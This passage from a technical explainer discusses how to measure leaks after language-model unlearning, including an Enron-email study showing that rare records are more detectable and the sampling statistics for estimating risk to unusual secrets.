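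Resampling by group corrects the width of the confidence interval, but it cannot reveal leaks that the prompts don't test for. If every prompt asks for the secret directly, every resample will miss indirect leaks. The tester also has to ask about the supporting facts and check whether they reveal the secret, ideally comparing the results with those from a model retrained without the secret.

### Secrets unlike the ones tested

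An average over randomly chosen secrets can hide a high risk for unusual ones. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, using emails from the Enron Corporation. The Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times in these emails, while 484, for Allentown, appears once. A random forget set will almost never include such a rare area code.

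The researchers compared three forget sets. The first was a random sample of emails with phone numbers. The second contained the same emails with every area code changed to 484, so that only the rarity of the code differed. The third contained real emails with the rarest area codes. After unlearning, they used the same AUC comparison as *MUSE* to measure how well an attacker could tell the forgotten emails from unseen ones, relative to a retrained model.

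With GPT-2, gradient ascent and the simplest attack, the score was 8.9% for the random emails, 14.0% for the altered ones and 12.7% for the real rare ones. The experiment compared each of the two rare sets with the random one across two models, seven unlearning methods and three attacks, for a total of 84 comparisons. In 68 of them, the rare set's score was at least 20% larger in absolute value than the random set's. In 12 others, all with Llama-2-7B, it was smaller.

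Much of the gap existed before unlearning. The original GPT-2 model scored 19.0% on the random emails, 28.3% on the altered ones and 34.0% on the rare ones. The rare emails may therefore have been easier to detect from the start, and the unlearning methods did not necessarily work less well on them. The results also have no uncertainty intervals, and the GPT-2 forget sets contained only 100 emails each. Chance matters most for the real rare emails, because they are different emails from those in the random set.

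These results can be reconciled with Krishnan and colleagues' finding that frequent facts were harder to remove, because the two studies tested different things. Krishnan and colleagues varied how often a fact appeared in training and tested whether the model could still state it. The Enron study varied how unusual a record's contents were and tested whether an attacker could detect that the record had been in the training data. Evaluations may therefore need to report results separately for frequent facts and for unusual records.

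Wei and colleagues propose reporting the worst score from the three forget sets. This draws attention to the group at risk, but the winner's curse makes the reported score somewhat too high. Reporting a separate score and interval for each type of secret avoids this bias, but requires testing enough unusual secrets. If unusual secrets make up 1% of the total, a random sample of 100 will include none 37% of the time.

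Suppose that 1% of secrets are unusual and leak 40% of the time, while the rest leak 5% of the time. The overall average is then 5.35%, which barely reflects the higher rate for unusual secrets. If a tester instead picks 50 secrets of each type and samples one answer per secret, the estimated rate for unusual secrets has a standard error of 7 points. The tester can still estimate the overall average by weighting the two rates by 1% and 99%, but its standard error is 3.1 points, compared with 2.3 for 100 random secrets.
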